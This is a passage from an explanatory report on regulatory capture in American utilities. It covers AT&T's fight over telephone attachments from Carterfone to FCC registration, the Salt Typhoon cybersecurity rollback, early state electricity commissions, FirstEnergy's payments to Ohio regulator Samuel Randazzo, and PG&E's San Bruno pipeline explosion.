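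Bazelon also criticised the procedure, though the court did not rule on it. AT&T could sell a device until the FCC ordered it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. Delay could therefore ruin a small competitor without hurting AT&T.

### Carterfone

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure its workers, its facilities or the public, or impair the telephone system. AT&T's revised tariff still prohibited most connections. The FCC let the tariff take effect that May and for years cited its prohibitions when people asked about attachments, without questioning whether they were lawful.

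In 1959, Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and the device passed speech between the telephone and the radio without a wired connection to the network. Carter sold about 3,500 by 1966, although AT&T told customers that they could lose their telephone service for using one. He sued under the antitrust laws, and the court left it to the FCC to decide whether the tariff was reasonable.

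By then the FCC's staff were less deferential to AT&T. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, who ran the bureau responsible for telephone companies, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage its network, and did not accept inconvenience to the device's users as sufficient harm. The bureau then recommended that the FCC strike down the tariff.

AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the whole system unless it controlled every part. It said that if a call failed, customers and companies would not know whose equipment was at fault, and that outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless, but he would not condemn a general ban on outside devices because he feared that others would seriously harm the network.

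In June 1968 the commissioners went further and struck down the whole ban. Johnson (1968), writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, answered AT&T's arguments by explaining that telephone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. They could revise those standards when they improved the network, and the owner of an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The FCC objected that AT&T had prohibited devices "without regard to" their effect on the system.

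### The protective devices

In late 1968, AT&T filed a tariff to replace the ban. It let customers wire other companies' equipment into the network, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. Dialling and other control signals also had to come from AT&T's equipment, so customers still could not replace their telephones with another company's.

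The requirement to use a protective device raised the price of competing equipment. Suppose AT&T charged $1,000 for an office telephone system and a rival charged $900. If the rival's customer also had to pay $150 for the device, AT&T's system would be cheaper.

Oakes explains why AT&T chose this approach. An internal group thought technical standards were feasible, but feared antitrust suits if AT&T judged its competitors' products. The group also thought that good equipment could endanger the network if someone installed or maintained it badly. A protective device would guard against both problems.

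But the tariff already included technical standards. According to the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), a customer's equipment could not send the central office a signal stronger than about 0.06 milliwatts (12 decibels below one milliwatt), averaged over three seconds. Other limits applied to particular frequencies. Equipment connected directly had to meet these limits and also use AT&T's device. If a laboratory could check that a product met the limits, AT&T needed some further reason to require the device, such as the risk of poor maintenance.

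The FCC let the tariff take effect on 1 January 1969 without approving it, and told its staff to hold informal technical conferences. The Justice and Defense departments had asked for an investigation, but groups representing retailers and oil companies, which had supported Carter, asked the FCC to accept the new terms. Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company that insisted on supplying every toaster. He argued that AT&T and large corporations would be well represented in closed meetings, while people who just wanted to buy their own telephone would have no representation.

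A dispute in California shows how hard it was to settle safety questions one product at a time. The state's utility commission first found "no room for doubt" that the Phonemaster, a device for diverting toll calls, was harmless, as the Supreme Court of California later recounted, but then agreed to rehear the case. The commission reasoned that even a well-designed unit would need some way of certifying its maintenance (California Public Utilities Commission, 1972). AT&T's local company had a protective device that needed six wires from the Phonemaster, but the Phonemaster's maker would provide only four. The phone company designed a version that worked with four, but it was more complex and more expensive.

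### The 1970 technical review

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences, a body that advises the government, to assess the risk. The fifteen-member panel included an AT&T assistant vice president and a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Other members came from customers and equipment makers, such as Xerox and the Penn Central railroad.

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connections would be harmful and found that the company's signal limits had a sound technical basis. Faulty equipment could put hazardous voltages on the lines, send signals that were too strong, or disrupt the signals that controlled calls. The voltages could hurt people, so this part of AT&T's argument concerned safety in the ordinary sense, unlike its objection that the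 Hush-A-Phone muffled speech.

The panel concluded that either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced programme to certify equipment, installation and maintenance would protect the network. The FCC could use either or both, and the choice depended on economic and social questions outside the panel's remit. AT&T later told the appeals court that the report had favoured its devices, on the grounds that a public agency and not a private company should run any certification programme. That was a good argument against letting AT&T certify its rivals, but it didn't apply to the FCC, which is a public agency.

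### Registration

In 1975 the FCC concluded that the protective devices were unnecessary. Various users had long connected other companies' equipment without them, and nobody had demonstrated any harm to the network. AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on actual harm. This record was imperfect evidence, because some of the users AT&T had exempted from its rules on control signals, such as railroads, power companies and the armed forces, probably had more skilled engineers than an ordinary office. Certification addressed this problem by testing the equipment itself.

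Under the registration rules of the mid-1970s, a manufacturer tested a product against published limits and submitted the results to the FCC. If the product passed, the FCC registered it, and customers could connect it directly to the network.

| Rule | What a competitor's wired equipment needed | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, until 1968 | An exception to the tariff | AT&T, subject to complaints to the FCC |
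| Protective devices, from 1969 | To meet signal limits and use AT&T's device | AT&T, which supplied the device |
| Registration, from the mid-1970s | To pass a published test | The FCC |

Registration kept the protection against dangerous voltages and signals but removed AT&T's power to decide which competitors could connect. Carter had needed years of litigation to show that his product was harmless, whereas later manufacturers had to show that theirs met requirements they knew before they designed anything.

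### Capture or caution?

Litton, a competing maker of office telephone systems, later argued in court that AT&T knew its protective devices were unnecessary and had fought certification to keep competitors out. The jury agreed that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded Litton more than $90 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge put the final judgment at $276,774,729 (Conner 1985). The appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983, but it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton.

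Other courts were more cautious. Judge Fletcher notes in an appeal opinion that the trial court in an antitrust suit by the Phonemaster's maker accepted AT&T's defence that its regulatory duties justified its conduct. In another suit, over the same equipment market, Judge Nordberg refused to treat the findings in Litton's case as settled.

AT&T's concern about the network was partly honest, but the company also used that concern to protect a profitable monopoly. The panel's findings support the first claim, and the Litton verdict supports the second. It is harder to say whether AT&T captured the FCC. The best evidence of entry-barrier capture is the Hush-A-Phone case, in which the FCC dismissed the complaint even though its own findings showed no harm to the network. The court's later test also provides a clear standard of the public interest. But there is little evidence of how AT&T influenced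 the FCC's decision. FCC officials may simply have absorbed the company's view that one firm must control the whole system, which would be closer to cultural capture.

The evidence of AT&T's intent is much stronger for the years after 1968, when the FCC was becoming less friendly to the company. The FCC's staff had challenged AT&T, and the commissioners had struck down its ban and eventually replaced its protective devices. But the FCC moved slowly, and the delay helped AT&T because the tariff system kept its restrictions in force while the FCC studied them.

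### The Salt Typhoon reversal

In a more recent dispute, an industry may have weakened the rules that govern it (corrosive capture). In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The FCC counted at least eight victims. The hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

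In January 2025, five days before a change of president, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in, and that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to violate the law. It also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

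Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, opposed them. On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules. The majority gave its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025):

- The 1994 law covered interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling extended to its whole network.
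- The FCC could enforce that law only through formal rules, and it had issued the ruling without asking for public comment.
- The ruling imposed the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first.
- Cooperation was working better. Carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who could access their systems, search for intruders and share more information about threats.

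Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that the law's instruction to "ensure" that only authorised interceptions took place did create a duty to secure networks. She also argued that voluntary promises would not protect the weakest company, and that after the next breach there would be no standard for judging what the carriers should have done. She had proposed developing clearer requirements through public comment, but the majority declined. Her proposal is a strong reply to the complaints about vagueness and procedure, because the FCC could have fixed both without abandoning mandatory requirements.

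The industry asked for this change, and the associations welcomed it in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). The majority also relied heavily on a letter from the same associations for its evidence that carriers had improved their security. Depending on regulated companies for important facts is a warning sign, but it does not prove capture. The legal objections were serious, and Brendan Carr, who led the FCC when it reversed the ruling, had already dissented from it in January. The election of a new president, who made Carr chairman, may explain the change just as well as lobbying does.

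The FCC still requires some security measures. In June 2026 it required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, firewalls and prompt security updates, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). It also exempted some operators of undersea cables from strict national security reviews if they self-certify that they meet high standards.

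Congress is considering a voluntary approach for telephone and internet carriers. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to bring carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies together to write best practices within 18 months. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the group would review the practices every two years or after a major incident. Cruz argued that rigid federal requirements quickly become outdated. Independent assessors could certify that a company followed the practices, but certification would be optional. In the 1970s, by contrast, telephone makers' equipment had to pass the FCC's test to connect directly to the network.

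## How did power companies influence state utility commissions?

American power companies asked for state regulation, and in its early decades they probably did better under it than they had under city regulation. Economists still disagree about whether this was capture. The clearest evidence comes from Ohio a century later, where the electricity company FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to benefit a lawyer who was about to become chairman of the state's utility commission. Almost all of the evidence concerns prices, profits and subsidies, so it reveals little about safety. The failures at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor and on Pacific Gas and Electric's pipelines need separate study.

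### Insull's offer

Early electricity companies needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets. Cities often gave overlapping franchises to several companies and relied on competition to control prices. Geddes (1992), in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, describes two opposing views of the results. One is that competition kept prices low. The other is that it left streets torn up and companies bankrupt, while bribed officials in some cities let mergers create monopolies. Some officials also extorted money from companies by threatening to let rivals into their territory, according to Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*.

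In June 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company and was president of the industry's trade association, proposed that private companies receive local monopolies and in return let public authorities limit their rates on the basis of costs. In a speech reproduced in part in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, he argued that competition frightened investors and so made capital expensive. The best service at the lowest price, he said, required "exclusive control of a given territory being in the hands of one undertaking". He also preferred a state regulator to a local one, according to Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*.

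Insull's point about capital was serious because power companies borrow heavily to build plants. If a company owes $10 million, cutting its interest rate from 8% to 5% saves $300,000 a year, which a regulator could require it to pass on to customers. But Insull also asked the government to keep out his rivals, a favour Stigler later expected most industries to want. Theodore Vail of AT&T adopted much the same plan for telephones about ten years later.

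Massachusetts began regulating electricity at state level in 1887, but other states took about twenty years to follow. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York passed laws that created powerful commissions. The Wisconsin commission could fix rates, control new generating capacity, regulate the securities a company issued, and keep out a new competitor by refusing it a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Other states copied Wisconsin's law, and Geddes counts 27 more states that passed similar laws by 1914.

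Insull got what he had asked for, but that doesn't prove that the industry caused it. Alternating current had let companies send power much further, so one large plant could serve many towns. By 1917 the cheapest plants produced at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about a third of the people in an average state. By then city governments were too small to oversee companies with such plants. Lyon and Wilson also note that many states began regulating insurance and securities between 1907 and 1913, which suggests a political movement that extended well beyond electricity.

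### Did regulation lower prices?

In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether commissions kept electricity prices down, as economists had long assumed. They compared states with and without commissions in the early 1920s, adjusting for income, the share of people living in cities, fuel prices and the use of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%, and the difference was statistically weak. The finding surprised economists and led them to measure the effects of many other kinds of regulation.

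The study also greatly underestimated the size of the effect, as Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993). The calculation marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the estimate ten times too small. Using base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones shrank it further, by a factor of about 2.3. When Peltzman repeated the work correctly on the original data, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half. The result was still too imprecise to rule out chance, but it turned a famous demonstration that regulation did nothing into weak evidence that it helped customers.

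The study's design had weaknesses that correcting the arithmetic could not fix. Cities still controlled franchises in states without a commission, so the study compared state regulation with city regulation, rather than with no regulation. It also looked at the states only after many had created commissions, so it could not show whether their prices had already been low before that.

Gregg Jarrell addressed both problems in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978). According to Geddes, Jarrell compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with states that adopted it later. Before regulation, the early group had 45% lower prices, 30% lower profits and 25% higher output per person, after adjusting for differences in costs and demand. If states had created commissions to restrain monopolies, those with high prices and profits should have acted first.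 After the early group adopted regulation, its average prices rose 25% and its profits rose 40%.

Lyon and Wilson instead describe prices as falling more slowly than in other states. In that case, bills may not have risen, and the harm to customers was missing a reduction.

Jarrell could be right even though the corrected 1962 data seem to favour regulation. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents a unit in the states that regulated late and 45% less, or 5.5 cents, in the states that regulated early. If regulation then raises the early states' price by 25%, to about 6.9 cents, it is still 31% lower than the late states' price. Someone who compared only the later prices would wrongly conclude that the commissions had made electricity cheaper.

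### Capture or protection for investors?

Higher prices may also have had a legitimate purpose. A company cannot move a power station, so a city could wait until one was built and then hold rates too low to recover its cost. Many states let cities set rates on their own when a franchise contract expired. Fear of this would lead investors to build too little. A state commission might have reassured them, and customers would have paid more but received a better supply.

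*The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) uses a hazard model to estimate the chance that a state without a commission would create one in a given period. Adoption was more likely where generating capacity was short, people were wealthier and fewer homes had electricity. Knittel concludes that states were responding to the failings of the old system and the interests of households. But states with a lot of industry and coal mining also adopted regulation sooner, so other groups may have mattered too. Lyon and Wilson add that low prices also predicted adoption in Knittel's results, as Jarrell's argument requires.

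A 2008 study by Neufeld, summarised by Lyon and Wilson, found that states with more generating capacity per person adopted regulation earlier. This suggests that regulation was meant to protect existing plants, whereas the shortages Knittel found suggest it was meant to get new ones built. Neither finding shows what the commissions did once they existed, because a state can create a regulator for good reasons and still lose control of it.

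Capture and investor protection would both raise prices, but they would have opposite effects on investment, so Lyon and Wilson examined investment after the change. A company that has captured its regulator can raise prices and sell less, so it needs fewer plants, while a company that trusts its regulator to let it recover its costs will build more. They used census figures collected every five years from 1902 to 1937, and accounted for growth in cities and manufacturing, existing capacity and how heavily companies used it.

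Private power companies invested less under state regulation than under city regulation. Where cities regulated them, private generating capacity grew by an average of about 117% in five years. State regulation reduced that growth by about 51 percentage points in a state with average urban growth. Lyon and Wilson estimate that without state regulation, capacity in 1937 would have been 75% higher in the average regulated state, 195% higher in fast-growing California, and only 2% higher in slow-growing New Hampshire.

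These estimates depend heavily on the method. A simpler calculation that ignored lasting differences between states showed almost no effect. Accounting for those differences produced a drop of 46 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. City-owned plants also had lower investment rates under state regulation, at least in the unadjusted averages. These plants had no shareholders to gain from restricting supply, so something else may have slowed investment by both kinds of owner. And if overlapping franchises had led rival companies to build more plants than a town needed, losing some of that investment did not hurt customers.

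Accounting gave companies another way to gain. A commission usually sets rates to cover a company's costs and a fair profit on its property:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × value of assets)

If a commission allows a 7% rate of return, a company with $100 million in assets can earn $7 million. If the company persuades the commission that the same assets are worth $120 million, it can earn $8.4 million without building anything. In a second study in 1979, Jarrell found that companies under state regulation recorded abnormally high asset values, and argued that they had manipulated their accounts to raise profits. Companies could afford the best lawyers and accountants for these disputes, and Lyon and Wilson suggest that commissions and customer groups may have been "outgunned", which would be a form of information capture.

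*Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) also supports the view that regulation served the companies. Upadhyaya and Mixon re-estimated the 1962 study using data over time, and allowed for prices affecting regulation as well as the reverse. They concluded that regulators tend to act when falling prices threaten producers' profits.

Together, the studies make it likely that state regulation benefited the early power companies. They are weaker evidence of capture, because averages across states don't show what any company did to influence a commission. Insull's speech shows what the industry wanted in 1898, but he gave it nine years before the Wisconsin law.

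Companies can also influence a regulator indirectly, by changing what the public believes. From 1928 to 1935 the Federal Trade Commission investigated utility propaganda in schools, universities and the press. This kind of influence is closest to cultural capture, but showing that it affected a state commission's decisions would take more evidence.

### When the commissions turned against the companies

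Electricity prices fell almost continuously from about 1925 to 1970, and companies rarely needed to ask for an increase. Their costs often fell before a commission lowered their rates, and they kept the difference until then. Customers were content because prices were falling anyway. A company could therefore profit from a slow commission without having captured it.

The same slowness hurt the companies in the 1970s, when fuel, borrowing and compliance with environmental rules became much more expensive. Customers organised against rate increases, and commissions began to reject requests for them. Some commissions also stopped companies from charging customers for new plants that the commission judged imprudent. Before 1968, power companies had consistently earned more on their shareholders' money than they paid on new debt. By 1981, they were earning 3.91 percentage points less than they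 paid on new debt.

Geddes sees this as politics damaging an efficient industry, and he may be right that some commissions kept rates too low. Either way, the companies had evidently not gained permanent control. The episode also fits Stigler's argument about scattered losses. Customers had little reason to study rate cases while prices were falling, but they organised once prices rose enough to notice.

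### FirstEnergy and the legislature

The Ohio case provides evidence that the statistical studies lack. In July 2021 federal prosecutors charged FirstEnergy with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if the company paid a penalty, cooperated and reformed itself. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement* (2021), the company accepted as true a long statement of facts that quotes text messages between executives and officials.

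In 2016 FirstEnergy reported heavy losses on power generation, especially at the subsidiary responsible for its nuclear plants. It first sought a federal rescue. It also began paying Generation Now, a nonprofit group, knowing that the Ohio legislator Larry Householder controlled it. Because such groups do not have to disclose their donors, an internal presentation called them FirstEnergy's "preferred manner of giving."

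The money helped Householder support candidates who would vote to make him speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. In October 2018 the nuclear subsidiary paid the group $500,000, and Householder was handed $400,000 of it at a meeting. He became speaker in January 2019 and introduced House Bill 6 in April. The bill provided a $1 billion rescue for two nuclear plants and guaranteed FirstEnergy's local electricity companies a fixed income from homes and businesses, based on 2018, a year of high sales.

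Householder's allies used the group's money to advertise for the bill, which passed in July 2019. Opponents then tried to put its repeal to a public vote. In October FirstEnergy sent Generation Now $13 million to help stop them, passing the money through a second nonprofit that the company funded and partly controlled. Prosecutors said the whole campaign against repeal cost $38 million, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*. FirstEnergy and its nuclear subsidiary paid Generation Now almost $60 million between 2017 and March 2020.

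This was bribery of a legislator. It was not regulatory capture in Posner's narrow sense, because the subsidy came from a statute that even an honest commission would have had to carry out.

### Randazzo and the commission

FirstEnergy also wanted help from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulated its local electricity companies. Their rate plan was due to end in 2024, and they would then have to file a new rate case. FirstEnergy expected the review to reduce its revenue, and executives called this expected loss the "Ohio hole".

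Samuel Randazzo was a lawyer for a group of large industrial customers, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. From 2010 to the start of 2019, FirstEnergy also paid more than $22 million to two firms he owned, according to the statement of facts from the U.S. Attorney's Office (2021). In 2015 FirstEnergy agreed to pay him more, and in exchange his group withdrew its opposition to a FirstEnergy rate plan. Commissions rely on opponents like this group to challenge a company's case, and FirstEnergy had weakened one of them long before Randazzo held any public office.

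In December 2018 the commission was looking for a new member. On 18 December two FirstEnergy executives visited Randazzo at his home and discussed the vacancy and the $4,333,333 in payments remaining under his consulting agreement until 2024. The next day one of the executives promised to pay it all at once, with "no discount". FirstEnergy had no legal obligation to pay it all then, but it sent the money on 2 January 2019.

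Ohio's appointment process should have made this harder. A nominating council gives the governor a list of candidates, and the state senate must approve the governor's choice. On 31 January, as the council prepared to vote, executives learned that a bankruptcy filing had revealed payments from the nuclear subsidiary to one of Randazzo's firms, and they feared he would have to withdraw. The council still gave him the most votes, and an executive wrote, "That bullet grazed the temple." Randazzo became chairman in April.

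FirstEnergy admitted that it made the payment so that Randazzo would use his office to help the company. He did so in several ways:

- In the summer of 2019 he worked on the wording of House Bill 6, including a section on audits, while keeping an executive informed.
- On 15 November he told an executive that the commission would deal with the 2024 problem the following Thursday. On that day, 21 November, the commission ruled that FirstEnergy's companies no longer had to file the rate case.
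- In January 2020 the commission approved FirstEnergy's plan for collecting its guaranteed income by five votes to none. An executive noted that the commission's staff had wanted changes.

The ruling of 21 November was worth more than it first appeared because the company's guaranteed income was due to last at least until the next rate case, and postponing that case could prolong both benefits. On 22 November, an executive sent Randazzo a picture of the company's rising share price with a note of thanks.

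This is the strongest evidence of intent in the American cases so far. Olney predicted that railroads could make use of their regulator, whereas FirstEnergy admitted paying for a regulator's help and recorded what it received. The November ruling was also the shift that Carpenter and Moss require, since it spared the company a check on its prices that the commission had previously imposed. The amount customers lost is less certain, because nobody can know what rates a full review in 2024 would have set.

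The capture worked through one person, the chairman, Randazzo. The other four commissioners may have voted with him in good faith, and the commission's staff resisted at least once. In March 2020 an executive wrote that people at the commission were asking about Randazzo, "does he work there or for us?"

In January 2020 Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, also asked a FirstEnergy executive whom he wanted for the next seat on the commission. The executive replied that Randazzo liked the current member, and Householder said he would take care of it. A company with enough influence over politicians can use them to choose its regulators, so it can get around rules that protect only the commission.

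### Convictions, penalties and the second indictment

FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million in 2021. Half went to the federal government and half to an Ohio programme that helps people pay their utility bills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*. In 2024 the company agreed to pay another $20 million to avoid prosecution by the state. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, found that the company had failed to keep accurate records of its payments to political nonprofits.

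Householder is serving 20 years in prison. A second man received five years for helping to block the repeal, and two others were cooperating with investigators and had not been sentenced as of June 2026. Randazzo resigned in November 2020 and later died while facing state and federal charges, so no jury decided whether he had taken a bribe.

The state also charged Charles Jones, FirstEnergy's former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its former chief lobbyist, over the payment to Randazzo. Their six-week trial ended in March 2026 without a verdict after nine days of deliberation. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors announced a new indictment on 4 June with a combined 22 counts, including bribery and conspiracy. At the time, both men were asking the judge to acquit them on the evidence from the first trial,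 and the company's admissions do not prove that either is guilty.

A main dispute at the trial was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when FirstEnergy paid him, a few weeks before the governor chose him. Jon Husted, who became Ohio's lieutenant governor that month, testified that the two executives were still pushing for someone else to get the job. This makes bribery harder to prove, but it matters less for judging the danger to the commission, because a chairman who has just received $4.3 million from a company he regulates has a serious conflict of interest whatever the payment was for.

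The commission has since been tougher on FirstEnergy. It cut one request for a $190 million rate increase to $34 million, although the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, warned in *FirstEnergy Rate Increase 24-0468-EL-AIR* that new charges could cancel out the reduction. On 30 November 2026 the commission's staff recommended steep cuts to the company's latest requests. Lutz (2026) reports in *FirstEnergy Ohio defends rate hikes ahead of public hearings* that the staff objected to more than $20 million in unexplained general expenses and $394,000 for coffee service.

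Customers have had less success undoing older decisions. In July 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the commission's approval of a fee to support coal plants, in a dispute rooted in the House Bill 6 scandal. The groups that brought the case said the decision had let utilities overcharge customers by about $115 million, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court upholds utility commission decision allowing coal plant bailout fee* (2026).

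## What did accident inquiries find about safety regulators?

The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear disaster concluded that the electricity industry had captured its regulator. American inquiries into a gas explosion at San Bruno, California, and a damaged reactor at Davis-Besse, Ohio, mostly blamed weak enforcement, a lack of expertise and misplaced trust in the companies being regulated. Inquiries can provide unusually good evidence because investigators often see documents and testimony that outsiders never do. But they are a poor guide to how common capture is, because they usually take place only after something has gone wrong.

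### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst beneath a street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The rupture threw a 28-foot length of pipe 100 feet, and the burning gas destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. Eight people died. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a poorly welded section of pipe that PG&E installed in 1956. A visible flaw in the seam grew, and the pipe burst when poorly planned electrical work raised the pressure. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the secretary of transportation, PG&E's records still described the pipe as seamless at the time of the accident.

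The California Public Utilities Commission, which grew out of the state's railroad commission, regulated both PG&E's rates and the safety of its pipelines. In 1961 it began requiring new pipelines in built-up areas to pass a water-pressure test at 1.5 times their maximum operating pressure, but it exempted existing pipelines. Federal regulators did the same in 1970. PG&E's line had a maximum of 400 pounds per square inch, so a test would have raised the pressure to 600. The NTSB thought this would probably have exposed the bad weld.

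The federal exemption appeared only at the last stage of rulemaking, so the public had no chance to comment on it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the federal pipeline safety agency reports that the exemption rested on a claim by another regulator, the Federal Power Commission, that thousands of miles of older pipeline could not meet the proposed standard at their existing pressures. The NTSB found no safety justification for the exemption, which spared companies great expense. This looks like corrosive capture, but the NTSB does not show that pipeline companies asked for the exemption.

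PG&E also took advantage of a later federal rule that let a company treat old manufacturing defects as stable as long as it kept the pressure below the highest level of the previous five years. In 2003 and 2008 PG&E raised the pressure to 400 pounds per square inch to set that level, which let it avoid inspecting the seams. A federal official testified that nobody had intended the rule to be used this way.

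The state commission audited PG&E's pipeline safety programme in 2005, with federal help, and again in 2010. The two audits found almost none of the problems that the NTSB later identified, though many should have been easy to detect. The 2005 audit did find that PG&E had no process for deciding where to install automatic or remote-controlled shutoff valves. In response, PG&E claimed in a 2006 memorandum that such valves would do little for safety. The commission apparently never checked this claim.

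The kind of rule the auditors had to enforce was part of the difficulty. Federal regulators had begun to set broad goals and let each company design its own programme, on the theory that a company knows its pipelines best. Unlike a railroad inspector checking couplers, a pipeline auditor had to judge whether a company's technical reasoning was sound, but the commission's auditors mostly verified paperwork.

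The NTSB concluded that the commission's "ineffective enforcement posture" had let PG&E's failures continue for many years. It also warned that setting rates could conflict with enforcing safety rules, but it gave no example of this happening at San Bruno.

### Why the California commission missed the danger

The Independent Review Panel (2011), a group of experts appointed by the state commission itself, described a regulator with too few people and the wrong skills. The gas safety group had 18 posts, two of them vacant, to oversee about 11,000 miles of large transmission pipelines. State law also required the group to inspect more than 3,200 small propane and mobile home systems at least once every five years. In 2008 its staff spent 43% of their inspection days on those small systems, 40% on large local distribution networks and only 17% on transmission pipelines like the one that exploded.

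Most of the auditors were general engineers who needed training in Oklahoma, but state budget rules restricted their travel. Low pay and slow hiring drove away good applicants. Charges on customers' bills supplied more than 80% of the commission's budget, but the governor's finance director decided how much it could spend, and the panel held the director ultimately responsible. These findings point to a shortage of money rather than capture. But the panel was reporting to the commission, which had reason to welcome an explanation that put the responsibility elsewhere.

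Money explains the weak enforcement less well. The commission's staff could penalise a company for overcharging customers, but they mostly just documented safety violations. To fine a large pipeline company, they had to ask the commissioners to open a formal investigation, which had happened in only two pipeline safety cases, San Bruno and a fatal PG&E explosion in Rancho Cordova in 2008. At the California fire marshal's office, which regulated oil pipelines, staff could impose penalties of up to $500,000 themselves.

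Everyone the panel interviewed supported a gradual approach to enforcement, because it kept relations cooperative and encouraged companies to report their own violations. That argument is reasonable, but we would also expect to hear it under cultural capture, and the panel's evidence doesn't settle whether capture explains the support.

PG&E's own management caused much of the failure. California's gas companies differed widely in how well they looked after their pipelines, even though they had the same regulator. PG&E told the panel that the commission had been granting it about 98% of the money it requested for complying with regulations, so strict limits on its rates were probably not to blame. The panel thought the company's leaders had focused too much on financial results and too little on safe operation.

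### The search for a favourable judge

In January 2014, while the commission was still deciding how to punish PG&E for the explosion, the company privately lobbied officials to have John Wong assigned as the administrative law judge in another case. The judge would hear evidence on PG&E's rates for gas transmission and storage from 2015 to 2017.

On 17 January, PG&E's vice president for regulatory relations, Brian Cherry, learned that the commission had chosen a different judge for the case. He wrote to Carol Brown, chief of staff to the commission's president, Michael Peevey, that the case was "now in jeopardy". Cherry also wrote to Commissioner Michel Florio, who complained that the judge was slow and advised PG&E to have him removed. "I'll do what I can on this end," Florio added.

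The judges' division then picked Julie Halligan, whom Brown recommended for her "vast gas pipeline experience". Cherry objected that Halligan had "a history of being very hard on us". He also warned that a colleague would now have more trouble inside PG&E over a separate matter. His warning hints at an exchange of favours but does not establish one. Two days later Brown said she was working on another change. Cherry replied, "You will own me if you do." On 27 January she told him Wong had the case.

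PG&E published these emails in September 2014, in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Notice of Improper Ex Parte Communications*, and said it believed the emails had broken the commission's rules. The company fired three executives, and Peevey withdrew from two cases and asked Brown to resign, according to Utility Dive. The acting chief judge took over the rate case from Wong but found "no evidence of any bias" on Wong's part. The commission fined PG&E about $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014).

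Other emails related more directly to safety. In July 2014 the city of San Bruno obtained messages that showed Peevey and his staff consulting PG&E about the size of its fine for the explosion, according to the Washington Examiner's *PG&E officials removed for improper communications*. In April 2018 the commission approved a $97.5 million settlement over PG&E's unreported private contacts with the regulator after the explosion, as Powell (2018) reports in *CPUC OKs $97.5M Deal Over PG&E San Bruno Blast Emails*.

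The emails are strong evidence that PG&E tried to influence the commission and that senior officials were willing to help. The officials replaced a judge who had relevant experience because the company feared she would be strict. But the emails date from more than three years after the explosion, so they cannot explain why auditors missed the company's bad records in 2005. The same relationship may have existed earlier and might have discouraged tough enforcement, but showing that would require evidence from before 2010.

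### PG&E's penalties and convictions

In April 2015 the commission voted 4–0 to penalise PG&E $1.6 billion, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* gives the breakdown:

- $850 million for safety work on transmission pipelines, most of it investment on which PG&E could not earn a profit
- $400 million in credits on customers' gas bills
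- $300 million as a fine paid to the state
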